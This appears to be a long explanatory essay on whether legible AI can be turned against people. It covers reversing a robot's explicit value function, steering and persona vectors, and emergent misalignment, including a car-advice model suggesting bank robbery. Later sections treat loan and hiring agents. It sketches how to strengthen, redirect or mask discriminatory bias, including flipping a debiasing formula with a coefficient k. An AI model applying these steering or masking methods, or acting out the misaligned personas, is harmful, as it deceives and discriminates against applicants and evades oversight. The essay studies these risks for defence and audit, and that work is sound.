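Being able to read the code doesn't give someone permission to change it. A manufacturer already has that permission and may have months to work, so saving a few hundred lines helps it little. A hacker who breaks in also becomes a designer but may have only minutes, so a one-line edit helps much more. The experiment is therefore more relevant to intruders than to manufacturers.

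### Would an opaque value function protect anyone?

Suppose the researchers had replaced the formula with a neural network that scored the predicted positions in a way nobody understood. Putting a minus sign in front of the network's output would still reverse the robot's choices. Whoever added it would have to know where the score comes out and that a high score means good, but not how the network works. So the inversion depends much more on the value function being *explicit*, meaning a separate component with its own output, than on its being legible. The competitive rule needs more legibility, because the editor has to know which score belongs to the robot and which to the human.

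Engineers could go further and train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, with no separate score for an intruder to negate. But a designer who controls the training could still reverse the reward, as in the Pong example. Someone can also corrupt a finished language model without understanding its internals by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on narrow examples of harmful behaviour can make a model misaligned much more broadly. In the tests that *Alignment Pretraining* reports, models trained this way gave substantially more misaligned answers. Fine-tuning takes more work than negating a score because it needs examples and computing time.

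Commenters on Winfield's blog post suggested spreading the ethics through the whole robot instead. One proposed a separate processor, wired directly to the motors, that would stop any movement it predicted would hurt someone, along with other independent checks elsewhere in the system. A hacker would then have to defeat several checks. The motor check would not have stopped Walter from pointing at the wrong button, because that injures nobody, so another check would have to detect deception. Another commenter proposed scoring an action's ethics and effectiveness together, so that an attacker who negated the total would get a robot that preferred harmful actions that don't work. An attacker who could read the formula might separate the two parts again, so hiding it would provide some protection in this case.

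Hiding the value function also makes it harder to catch a bad designer. Byford, replying in the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, warned that machine learning could make it impossible to question a moral agent's intentions, whether or not its designer meant well. In the same collection, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson argue that an explicit ethical principle should drive a machine's behaviour so that people can examine the justification for what it does. An inspector who compared Walter's installed code with an approved copy would find the minus sign almost immediately. If Walter used an opaque network instead, the inspector could tell from the same comparison that some numbers had changed, but not what the change did.

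### Why the roboticists turned to law

Vanderelst and Winfield argued in 2016 that preventing unethical robots was beyond the scope of engineering. They saw robots as tools and held that people are always responsible for what robots do. They wanted a governance framework backed by legislation, and warned that without one, developing ethical robots would increase misconduct instead of reducing it. By then, several groups had drafted principles for robotics, but none were legally binding, although laws on weapons and product liability already covered some robots.

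This argument is convincing about manufacturers. A company that sells a dishonest robot controls any lock its engineers install, and the 2018 version says that no technical step would remove this risk. It relies instead on ethical standards and the fear of scandal, citing Volkswagen's 2015 diesel emissions affair, but that fear deters a company only if someone outside it can discover the dishonesty.

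The argument is weaker against hackers. Vanderelst and Winfield dismiss encryption and authentication because these would not deter the most determined attackers, but laws don't deter them either. They seem to have accepted this by 2018, when they wrote that even strong governance would leave serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

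Leaving out explicit ethical rules also has drawbacks. Fossa, another contributor to the 2019 collection, argues that driving has a moral side even when a machine does it. Society could ban self-driving cars, ignore the moral side, or build in a way of handling it, and he prefers the last option. A car with no explicit ethical rules will still brake for some things and swerve around others, but its priorities will be scattered across the rest of its software, where both hackers and regulators would have more trouble finding them.

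## Can language models be steered in the same way?

The makers of an ordinary language model don't give it a list of named concepts or a separate ethics score whose sign someone could reverse. Anyone who wants to turn a trait such as politeness up or down first has to find it in the model, usually by comparing the model's internal activity when the trait is present and when it is absent.

### Finding a direction

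A language model processes text in a series of *layers*. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or piece of a word. In the Llama models tested in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in space, so the gap between two points has a length and a direction.

To locate a trait, they run text that shows it and similar text that doesn't through the model, and record the activations at one layer. Then they average each group and subtract:

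v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for the activations with the trait and h⁻ for those without it. The result v is a *steering vector*. While the model writes an answer, they add a multiple of v to its activations at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive α should increase the trait, and a negative α should reduce it. The vector corresponds to the constant c in West and Aydin's argument.

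Suppose a layer had only two numbers and someone wanted to control how formal the model's replies are. Two formal replies produce the activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6). Two casual replies produce (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). So:

v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

A reply halfway between the two styles might start at (3.5, 4). Setting α = 0.5 moves it to (5, 6), the formal average, and setting α = −0.5 moves it to (2, 2), the casual average. Setting α = 3 would move it to (12.5, 16), far outside the model's normal range, and the model may then write nonsense.

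Raj checked that the effect of steering came from the vector's particular direction and not just from disturbing the model. Across four models and seven behaviours, steering changed the probability of the targeted answer by about 12 percentage points on average, on multiple-choice questions not used to build or tune the vectors. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and the same was true of vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled.

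The person doing this needs example texts and access to the activations, but doesn't have to know what any of the 4,096 numbers means. Editing a SCoBot is quite different, because each number there has a known meaning. In steering, a person reads only the vector's label, which comes from whoever chose the examples.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues applied this method to character traits in *Persona Vectors*, a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The traits included evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and hallucination (making things up).

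Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They write one instruction that brings out a trait and one that suppresses it, and have the model answer questions under each. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for both the trait and coherence, and only answers that pass on both scores count towards the averages. They used 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction for each trait, which makes 100 answers, so the procedure needs little data.

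Besides steering, a persona vector can help a developer monitor fine-tuning and screen training data. Both uses depend on measuring how far the activations lie along the vector:

score = (h · v) / |v|

In the formality example |v| is 5, so the formal average scores (5×3 + 6×4) / 5 = 7.8 and the casual average scores 2.8. If a model's ordinary replies averaged 5.3 before fine-tuning and 7 afterwards, the training has made it more formal, and a developer can detect this without reading the replies. The developer can also score the training examples and remove those most likely to shift the model in an unwanted direction.

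In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering changes sycophancy and hallucination in three open models, using Chen and colleagues' extraction procedure unmodified. First they subtracted the vector while the original models were answering. Before steering, the models showed the traits at rates of 4% to 34%, and the strongest subtraction brought the rates below 6%. The answers mostly stayed coherent, but steering Llama against hallucination lowered its coherence score to 40%.

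Their main interest was *preventative steering*, which works the other way round. The developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning the model on data that would teach it that trait. Since the vector already supplies the trait, training has less reason to write it into the model's weights. The developer then removes the vector. Without this protection, fine-tuning on such data raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest preventative steering, Tang and colleagues measured these rates:

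| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

So the protection was partial, and in Llama it hardly reduced hallucination. Stronger steering did little harm to general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across steering strengths. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise.

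Steering can reduce performance more on other tests. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the estimated drop in scores on MMLU and two similar tests within three percentage points, then used them on school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, which a developer who checked only the first three tests would not have seen. However, there were only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases.

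Preventative steering also complicates the comparison with Walter's minus sign. Adding the hallucination vector while a model answers should make it hallucinate more, but adding it during training can make the model hallucinate less than it otherwise would. An inspector who found the vector and a plus sign in a company's code would still need to know whether the company added the vector during training or while the model was answering.

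### Emergent misalignment

Persona vectors attracted interest partly because of a discovery about fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this spread of bad behaviour beyond the narrow training task *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect well beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They then asked each model 44 questions designed to draw out bad behaviour and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers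 in the same areas did not.

One of the models had learned only bad advice about cars. When someone asked it for ten quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and they are also harder to spot when checking training data by eye.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers. Because a reward is only a number and contains far less information than a written example, they take this result as a sign that the model already had some representation of a badly behaved character that training only had to strengthen. Some of the misaligned models mentioned such a character in their written reasoning, for example a "bad boy persona".

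This would explain why training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour in other situations. A model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text. If it is then trained to give bad car advice, it can succeed by becoming more like a careless or malicious person, who also behaves badly in other situations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites evidence that training progresses faster by adjusting a general persona than by learning the narrow behaviour alone.

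### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, so researchers can steer with it as they do with v. Unlike with v, they don't have to name a trait in advance, because the autoencoder finds the features and people work out afterwards what each one responds to.

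The autoencoder found 2.1 million features in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues compared the features' activity before and after the bad fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They steered the original model with each of these, at strengths that left no more than 10% of its answers incoherent, and picked out the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest feature, named the *toxic persona*, responds most in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less frequent. The toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

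The feature was also a good warning sign. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one that Wang and colleagues examined. In another test, they mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared in the models' answers once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad examples, when the models still scored zero for misalignment.

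Steering away from the toxic persona almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but worked less well on the one trained on bad legal information, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5%.

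Wang and colleagues caution that they had an easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, a grader could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short. The search would be harder for a developer who suspects that something is wrong but doesn't know what it is.

### Raising a trait with the same measurement

A developer who wants to lower a trait and a designer who wants to raise it need the same vector v. The standard sycophancy vector in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) is built to point towards sycophancy, so the experimenters use a negative coefficient to reduce it. Raj tested steering in both directions for this reason. A company that publishes a vector so that others can detect sycophancy also gives them a way to produce it, if they can access the activations of the model it came from.

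The strongest evidence from newer models is a replication by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They repeated the search for persona features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, asking eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Steering Gemma 3 with one feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from bad fine-tuning in any of the four models. Steering also cut the misalignment of some fine-tuned models to about 1%.

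Gemma 3 was the extreme case. The strongest feature in Qwen reached only 16%, less than bad fine-tuning achieved in the same model. The models have 7 to 27 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and Vetter and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

They acknowledge that the work is dual-use but argue that its benefits outweigh the marginal risk, since other researchers have already published ways to misalign models by fine-tuning. That argument is weaker for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, because steering a single feature in Gemma 3 did more damage than the fine-tuning.

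Inducing and removing misalignment are also less symmetrical than the formula suggests. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from misaligned versions of the same models. Vetter and colleagues suspect that suppression works best when the feature matches the cause of the model's bad behaviour. If so, suppressing a feature linked to megalomania may do little for a model that has learned to be covertly unhelpful.

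Some features are more useful for repairing a model than for harming it. Bad fine-tuning weakens some features and strengthens others, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that restoring some of the weakened ones can re-align a model. Many of the features that worked best had only a limited ability to misalign the original model when suppressed. Vetter and colleagues likewise cut Llama's misalignment after medical training from 23% to under 2% by restoring a feature connected with the assistant describing its own role. If such features are common, a developer could share some tools for repair without sharing equally effective tools for harm.

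### Side effects

In the formality example, suppose the second number mostly tracks reply length. The formal replies were longer than the casual ones, so v contains length as well as formality, and subtracting it makes answers both more casual and shorter. Real examples differ in many such ways at once.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how often steering one behaviour changes others. They steered three open models on one behaviour at a time and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Side effects appeared in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The typical side effect was small, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, but effects of this size add up across thirty behaviours.

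About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which models became either more elaborate or more terse. For example, making a model show more initiative also tended to lengthen its explanations.

The side effects also depended on which behaviour in a pair was steered. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were clear, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. A designer can't predict these side effects by checking whether two vectors point the same way, because the result is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

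Steering can strengthen or weaken a model's safeguards as a side effect, so Tang and colleagues recommend several safety tests as well as tests of ability. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that steering a model towards narrow misbehaviour can make it misbehave more broadly, much as fine-tuning can.

These side effects are a problem for everyone, but more for some than for others. A company needs its repaired model to remain pleasant, accurate and good at mathematics. Someone who only wants to make a model unpleasant can tolerate many side effects. A designer who wants a model to seem normal while treating certain users badly needs to limit them, as the company does, because strange behaviour elsewhere might reveal the change.

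### From one setting to another

Steering can fail even on the behaviour it targets. Ong and colleagues could reliably steer only 47 to 52 of their 67 behaviours, depending on the model. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts. All of them worked on average, but the effect varied widely between questions and often went the wrong way. The resulting vectors also often pointed in different directions, which would be odd if they all captured the same trait.

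Vectors often lose strength on a new topic. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language research, and did the reverse. Among the vectors that clearly worked on their own topic, the median vector kept 46.5% of its effect on the other topic.

Steering was less reliable in free writing than on multiple-choice questions. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy averaged 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering, as intended. But hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 when Raj steered in either direction. A developer who had tested the hallucination vector only on multiple-choice questions might have released a supposedly repaired model that hallucinated slightly more than before.

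Results also differ between models. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes vectors meant to make models acknowledge, in their written reasoning, cues that researchers had put in the question. The vectors affected Gemma-3 12B but not the newer Qwen-3.5 9B. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), vectors for ten traits worked more reliably on the model they came from than on another.

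Moskvoretskii and colleagues found an important exception when they extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3, an open model whose makers published copies saved at many points during its training. Vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy appeared after only 0.22% of the original training. These early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

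This suggests that the later training that turns a model into a polite assistant leaves the unwanted characters in place but makes them less likely to appear. It also means that someone can find a usable vector in an early public copy of a model and apply it to the finished version, if they can access that version's activations.

### What the labels mean

A person who steers by label relies on the label being right. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) includes a case where a label would mislead. The experimenters derived a direction by comparing questions that a model answered correctly with questions for which it had no correct answer. This direction could be labelled "doesn't know", but it mainly separated questions the model would skip from questions it would get right. The models declined to answer most of the questions, and these refusals made up between 68% and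 92% of the "no correct answer" group in the three models. Subtracting the direction to make a model more knowledgeable might only make it guess more.

The same paper distinguishes detecting a trait from steering it, both of which could be called "locating" it. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The direction that worked best for probing differed slightly from the one that worked best for steering, which was closer to the plain difference of averages. A good detector for a trait is therefore not necessarily the best control for it. This favours publishing detectors, but only slightly, because the two directions are related and the difference of averages is easy to compute.

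Features from autoencoders have a similar problem. Vetter and colleagues picked 126 features because their descriptions, many of them written by a language model, suggested a link with misalignment or safety. Steering with these features induced misalignment in only 20% of cases. The descriptions were still useful, because features chosen at random almost never induced it. A feature's rise during bad fine-tuning also did not indicate how well it would steer.

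Screening training data with such features can go wrong in the same way. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many fictional villains, stories of domination and cynical opinion pieces. Training on this human writing didn't produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. The rate reached 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers, after training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same pages. Removing every page that activated a villain feature would discard a lot of fiction, with little evidence that the fiction by itself does harm.

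### Corrections by people who are not specialists

Steering a language model currently takes skill. Someone has to choose the examples, the layer and the strength, and the right strength can differ tenfold between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* uses a coefficient of 2,000 for Gemma and 200 for Qwen.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a tool that would hide these choices from its users, who are experts in other fields. For example, a doctor could ask why a model keeps recommending a certain drug, get an explanation in medical terms and tell the system to correct the fault, all without needing to understand how the model works. The software would form hypotheses about the model's internals, test them, make the edit and predict its side effects.

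The proposal is still a research agenda with eight open questions, but part of it looks feasible. Ong and colleagues used only the unsteered model to predict whether a large side effect would raise or lower a behaviour, and they were right in 68% to 78% of cases. Such a prediction would be a helpful warning to a doctor, but it would be wrong about a quarter of the time, and the doctor could not tell which predictions were wrong.

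Such a tool would remove the need for technical skill, one of the few things a bad designer still needs to steer a model. The same software would handle the doctor's request to stop favouring a drug and a drug company's request to start favouring it. Each request would at least be in plain language, so a hospital could keep a record that its staff can read, unlike a list of 4,096 numbers. A dishonest user could word a request misleadingly, so the record would also need to include the tested effects of the edit.

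## How could a discriminatory designer make a misaligned agent worse?

A discriminatory designer can build on the unintended biases that training often produces. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that language models favour female and Black job candidates and penalise disabled ones. It traces part of this pattern to alignment training, which is meant to make models well behaved. That training shifted the models' internal representations of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and shifted their representations of race and gender in the opposite direction.

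An engineer who can interpret a model may find such a bias and remove it, but a discriminatory designer who finds it can leave it in place, strengthen it, or redirect it at another group.

### A loan agent with a postcode rule

Here is an invented example. A lender uses a readable agent that scores each applicant and approves anyone with at least 50 points:

score = income points + repayment points − w × (1 if the applicant lives in district B, otherwise 0)

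Most residents of district B belong to an ethnic minority. Nobody meant the agent to use the district, but it learned from past loan officers' decisions, which were harsher there, and training set w to 2. The agent is therefore slightly misaligned, since the lender wanted it to judge only whether people will repay.

Districts A and B each have 100 applicants. Without the deduction, 60 in each district would reach 50 points. Six of the 60 in district B have only 50 or 51 points, so the deduction puts them below 50 and the agent rejects them. The agent approves 60 people in A and 54 in B, a disparate impact ratio of 0.90.

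An honest engineer who noticed the deduction would check whether people in district B repay less reliably than people elsewhere with the same income and history. If they don't, the engineer would set w to 0. The six would then get their loans, and the ratio would rise to 1. If a neural network replaced the formula, the engineer would also have to check that it wasn't reconstructing the district from other data, such as the applicant's bank branch.

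A designer who discovers the rule and likes it can *leave* it in place, which takes no work and creates no edit for anyone to find. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* counts a neutral practice as proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the discriminator at least partly because of its disparate impact. By that definition, the two-point deduction could become proxy discrimination without any change to the agent, if the designer keeps it because of the people it excludes. According to the article, firms can also proxy discriminate unwittingly, when group membership itself helps to predict something they legitimately want to know.

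Real companies have faced this choice. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about Evolv, a firm that predicted which workers would soon quit. Evolv found that the distance between a worker's home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It stopped using this distance because it knew that residential segregation could make it closely correlated with race. Other companies kept using it for the same purpose. Barocas and Selbst don't accuse those companies of prejudice, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether a company kept the predictor for its accuracy or in order to discriminate.

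*Strengthening* the rule means raising w. At w = 10, another 18 people in district B, with 52 to 59 points, lose their loans. Approvals there fall to 36 and the ratio to 0.60, which is low enough to attract scrutiny. A more careful designer might look through the scores first. If six of those 18 people have 52 or 53 points, setting w to 4 would leave 48 approvals and a ratio of 0.80, which just meets the common threshold.

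*Redirecting* the rule means aiming it at other people. Suppose the designer dislikes a small group that makes up 20 of the applicants in district A, all of whom went to the same school. The designer sets w to 0 and takes ten points off anyone who attended that school. Twelve of the 20 would otherwise have got loans, and five of those twelve have scores in the fifties, so they now miss out. The five versions of the agent compare as follows:

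| Version | Rule a reader would see | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio between districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | None | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Left in place | District B: −2 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 |
| Strengthened with care | District B: −4 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Strengthened | District B: −10 | 60 | 36 | 0.60 |
| Redirected | School: −10 | 55 | 60 | 0.92 |

The redirected agent approves 35% of the targeted group, compared with 60% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.58. Someone who compared only the districts would miss this gap and think the redirected agent was fairer than the original.

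A person who read the rules would do better. A ten-point deduction for a postcode is easy to notice, and comparing the rules with last month's version would show that someone had raised it from two. But the reader would already have to know who lives in district B and who attended the school, and wouldn't learn from the rules why anyone had chosen ten points.

### Masking

Barocas and Selbst use *masking* to mean intentional discrimination that hides behind an innocent-looking factor. An employer might search its data for features that reliably but not obviously indicate race, then base its hiring on them. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* points out that prejudice motivates both the decision to infer who belongs to a group and the decision to disadvantage them for it. A designer who finds the postcode rule can skip the first decision, because the agent already learned the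 proxy in training.

The scheme works because accidents are so common. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, say that discrimination arising from data mining is almost always unintentional, and that it can be unusually hard to trace to its source or explain to a court. Their testimony of the previous year describes several ways it happens:

- An employer has to turn the vague idea of a "good" employee into something measurable, and some definitions disadvantage one group more than others.
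- Past decisions used as training examples may carry past prejudice.
- The records may include too few people from a group to show what success looks like among them.
- The available details may be too coarse, as when an employer relies on a university's reputation because it is free to check.

A designer could also make any of these mistakes on purpose and claim it was an accident. The testimony mentions an employer that had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges. A computer that learned from those hiring decisions might go on rejecting women. A designer who wanted that result could deliberately choose those records and later blame the data.

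Proving intent means showing why someone made a choice, and two lenders can run identical agents for different reasons. One may never have noticed the postcode rule, while the other saw it and welcomed it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) write in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* that human decisions are so ambiguous that it is often extraordinarily hard for the legal system to determine whether anyone has discriminated.

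Without proof of intent, victims of employment discrimination in the United States have to rely mainly on disparate impact. This is difficult because an employer can defend a practice that predicts job performance, and Barocas and Selbst observe that the purpose of data mining is to find such predictors. Lending comes under different statutes, but if the same reasoning applied, it would help a lender defend a postcode rule that really did predict repayment. It would be less help in defending eight extra points that no repayment record supports.

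Even so, Barocas and Selbst considered masking a less pressing problem than accidental discrimination. They argued that most employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from a complicated and costly way of hiding it. That is a good argument about marginal risk, but it is weaker for a legible agent, because the lender in the example doesn't have to search for a proxy and can change its weight in a few seconds. The argument also covers only the benefit of concealment. An edited agent applies the prejudice to every applicant, while a biased loan officer can turn away only the people whose files that officer handles.

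Legibility also makes some forms of masking riskier for the designer. Changing a 2 to a 10 in a readable agent leaves a record that could serve as evidence of intent. A cautious discriminator therefore has a reason to leave the 2 alone and avoid creating that record.

### Turning bias up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet

A language model has no separate line for the postcode that a designer could edit, so the designer would have to find a bias among its internal features. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early test of whether this works, on a model that is now several generations old. Anthropic had previously amplified a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, which made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. For this test, it chose 29 of the model's millions of features, all linked to social bias or political ideology, and steered the model with each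 one at strengths from −20 to 20.

For all 29 features, the model's general ability held up at strengths between −5 and 5, which surprised the researchers. Outside that range, its scores on knowledge tests fell sharply, and at the extremes it sometimes became unusable.

The researchers measured nine kinds of social bias with BBQ, a standard set of multiple-choice questions. Raising a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, and the score for age bias by 17%. A second feature, for neutrality, also lowered all nine scores but slightly reduced accuracy. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, however, raised the gender bias score by 10%. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age.

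The experiment did test the harmful direction, though its purpose was to reduce bias. It is only modest evidence about discrimination, because answering a multiple-choice question about people differs from deciding whether to give one of them a loan. The scores were also noisy, since they came from ten sampled answers per question. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may simply have dwelt on gender bias so much that the test counted its answers as more biased.

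An honest engineer who turned up the "gender bias awareness" feature, hoping to make the model more careful, would also have raised its bias scores. As with the features that Vetter and colleagues tested, the feature's label did not reliably predict its effect.

Political features had larger effects. Steering with the feature for a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased the model's anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%. A designer who wanted more anti-immigration answers would have done better with the abortion feature, and could have discovered this only by testing.

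### Reversing a repair to hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied how language models decide whether to interview a job applicant. They gave the models real résumés with names that suggested a race and gender, along with instructions not to discriminate. In this simple setting, four open models showed a racial gap of less than 2%.

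The gap grew when the researchers made the prompt more realistic. They added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates then reached 12%. They consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from one company's description. This helps anyone who wants to mask discrimination, because employers ordinarily ask for selective screening.

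The models also used colleges as proxies for race. The researchers removed identifying details from the résumés and added membership in an alumni group. Applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, did better than those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks compared the models' average activations for the two racial groups and found the direction u that separates them. They did the same for gender. Then they calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, and moved every applicant there:

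h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

Here h stands for the activations and u has length 1. Suppose White applicants average 3 along the race direction and Black applicants average 7. The formula moves everyone to the midpoint, 5, so their position along that direction no longer distinguishes the two groups.

This reduced the gaps to less than 1% in most cases and less than 2.5% in all of them. Scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The repair also removed most of the bias linked to colleges, although the researchers had found their directions using short synthetic profiles that didn't involve those colleges. This suggests the models had been treating the college much as they treated a name.

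Karvonen and Marks didn't test the reverse. They write that they wanted to neutralise race and gender instead of pushing the model one way or the other. Still, their formula suggests what a discriminatory designer might try. Put a number k in front of the correction:

h′ = h − k(h · u − b)u

| k | White applicants' average | Black applicants' average | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
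| 0 | 3 | 7 | Leaves it in place |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Removes it |
| −1 | 1 | 9 | Doubles it |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | Swaps the groups |

Only k = 1 has experimental support, and other values would probably work less well. The researchers applied their correction at every layer, and each layer passes most of its activations on to the next. Repeating the k = 1 repair does no harm because an applicant already at the midpoint stays there. But repeating k = −1 would keep doubling the difference until the model wrote nonsense, and repeating k = 2 would tend to swap the groups and then swap them back. The designer would have to choose particular layers and tune the strength, as with any other steering. Even a well-intentioned repair can fail. When the researchers set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

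If someone did get a harmful version to work, it would be worse than the postcode rule. A single edit could affect names, colleges and perhaps other clues to race without the designer having to list them, and the rules would contain no line for a reader to question.

### Later tests of the harmful direction

More recent work has tested parts of what Karvonen and Marks left out. The closest to the lending example is *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), which studies a model whose credit approvals look even-handed but whose internal states differ between demographic groups. The experiment takes the average difference between the groups' internal states, adds it to the model's internal state as it processes individual applications, and counts how many decisions flip. It does this at every second layer, at several strengths and in opposite directions, to test whether the model treats the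 groups symmetrically. The experiment is meant to detect hidden bias, but a designer could use the same procedure to search for the layer and strength that turn the most approvals into refusals.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) studies hiring by steering models along a direction for expertise. Positive and negative steering both noticeably changed the hiring rate in every model tested. This steering affects all applicants, so it isn't discriminatory by itself, but a designer could steer negatively only for applicants with certain names. That would be masking inside the model, since a lack of expertise sounds like a good reason to reject someone. The experiment did not test this selective use.

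There is direct evidence that steering can strengthen bias in image systems. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) studies image models in which a written phrase steers attention to part of a picture. Given a neutral word such as "person", the released model selected a man 84.6% of the time, compared with about 55% when steering was switched off. In the training captions, such words referred to a man 63% of the time. In all seven versions tested, phrases about crime directed the model's attention towards Black people. The bias came from the components added for steering, and the racial bias grew as the steering got stronger.

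A designer who liked that unintended bias could increase it with a control the system already has. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the models recognised gender correctly in 94% to 99% of images for every race.

*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) examines how to inject chosen biases into diffusion language models, which write by filling in hidden words over several rounds instead of working from left to right. It uses "closed-loop" steering, which adjusts how it steers the model according to feedback. Researchers are therefore now studying deliberate bias injection directly, and no longer only inferring it from work on repairing bias.

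### When agents can see one another's group

A designer might also give an agent information about people's groups and rely on training to make it discriminate. Weller cites a simulation by Hammond and Axelrod in which nearly all the agents came to favour their own tribe, and he takes this as a case of transparency leading to discrimination.

Each simulated agent belonged to one of four visible tribes and had one of four strategies: cooperate with everyone, with nobody, only with its own tribe, or only with other tribes. Agents that did well had more offspring, which inherited their tribe and strategy with occasional mutations. After 2,000 rounds, about three quarters of the agents on average cooperated only with their own tribe, somewhat fewer than Weller's description suggests. Another 15% cooperated with everyone.

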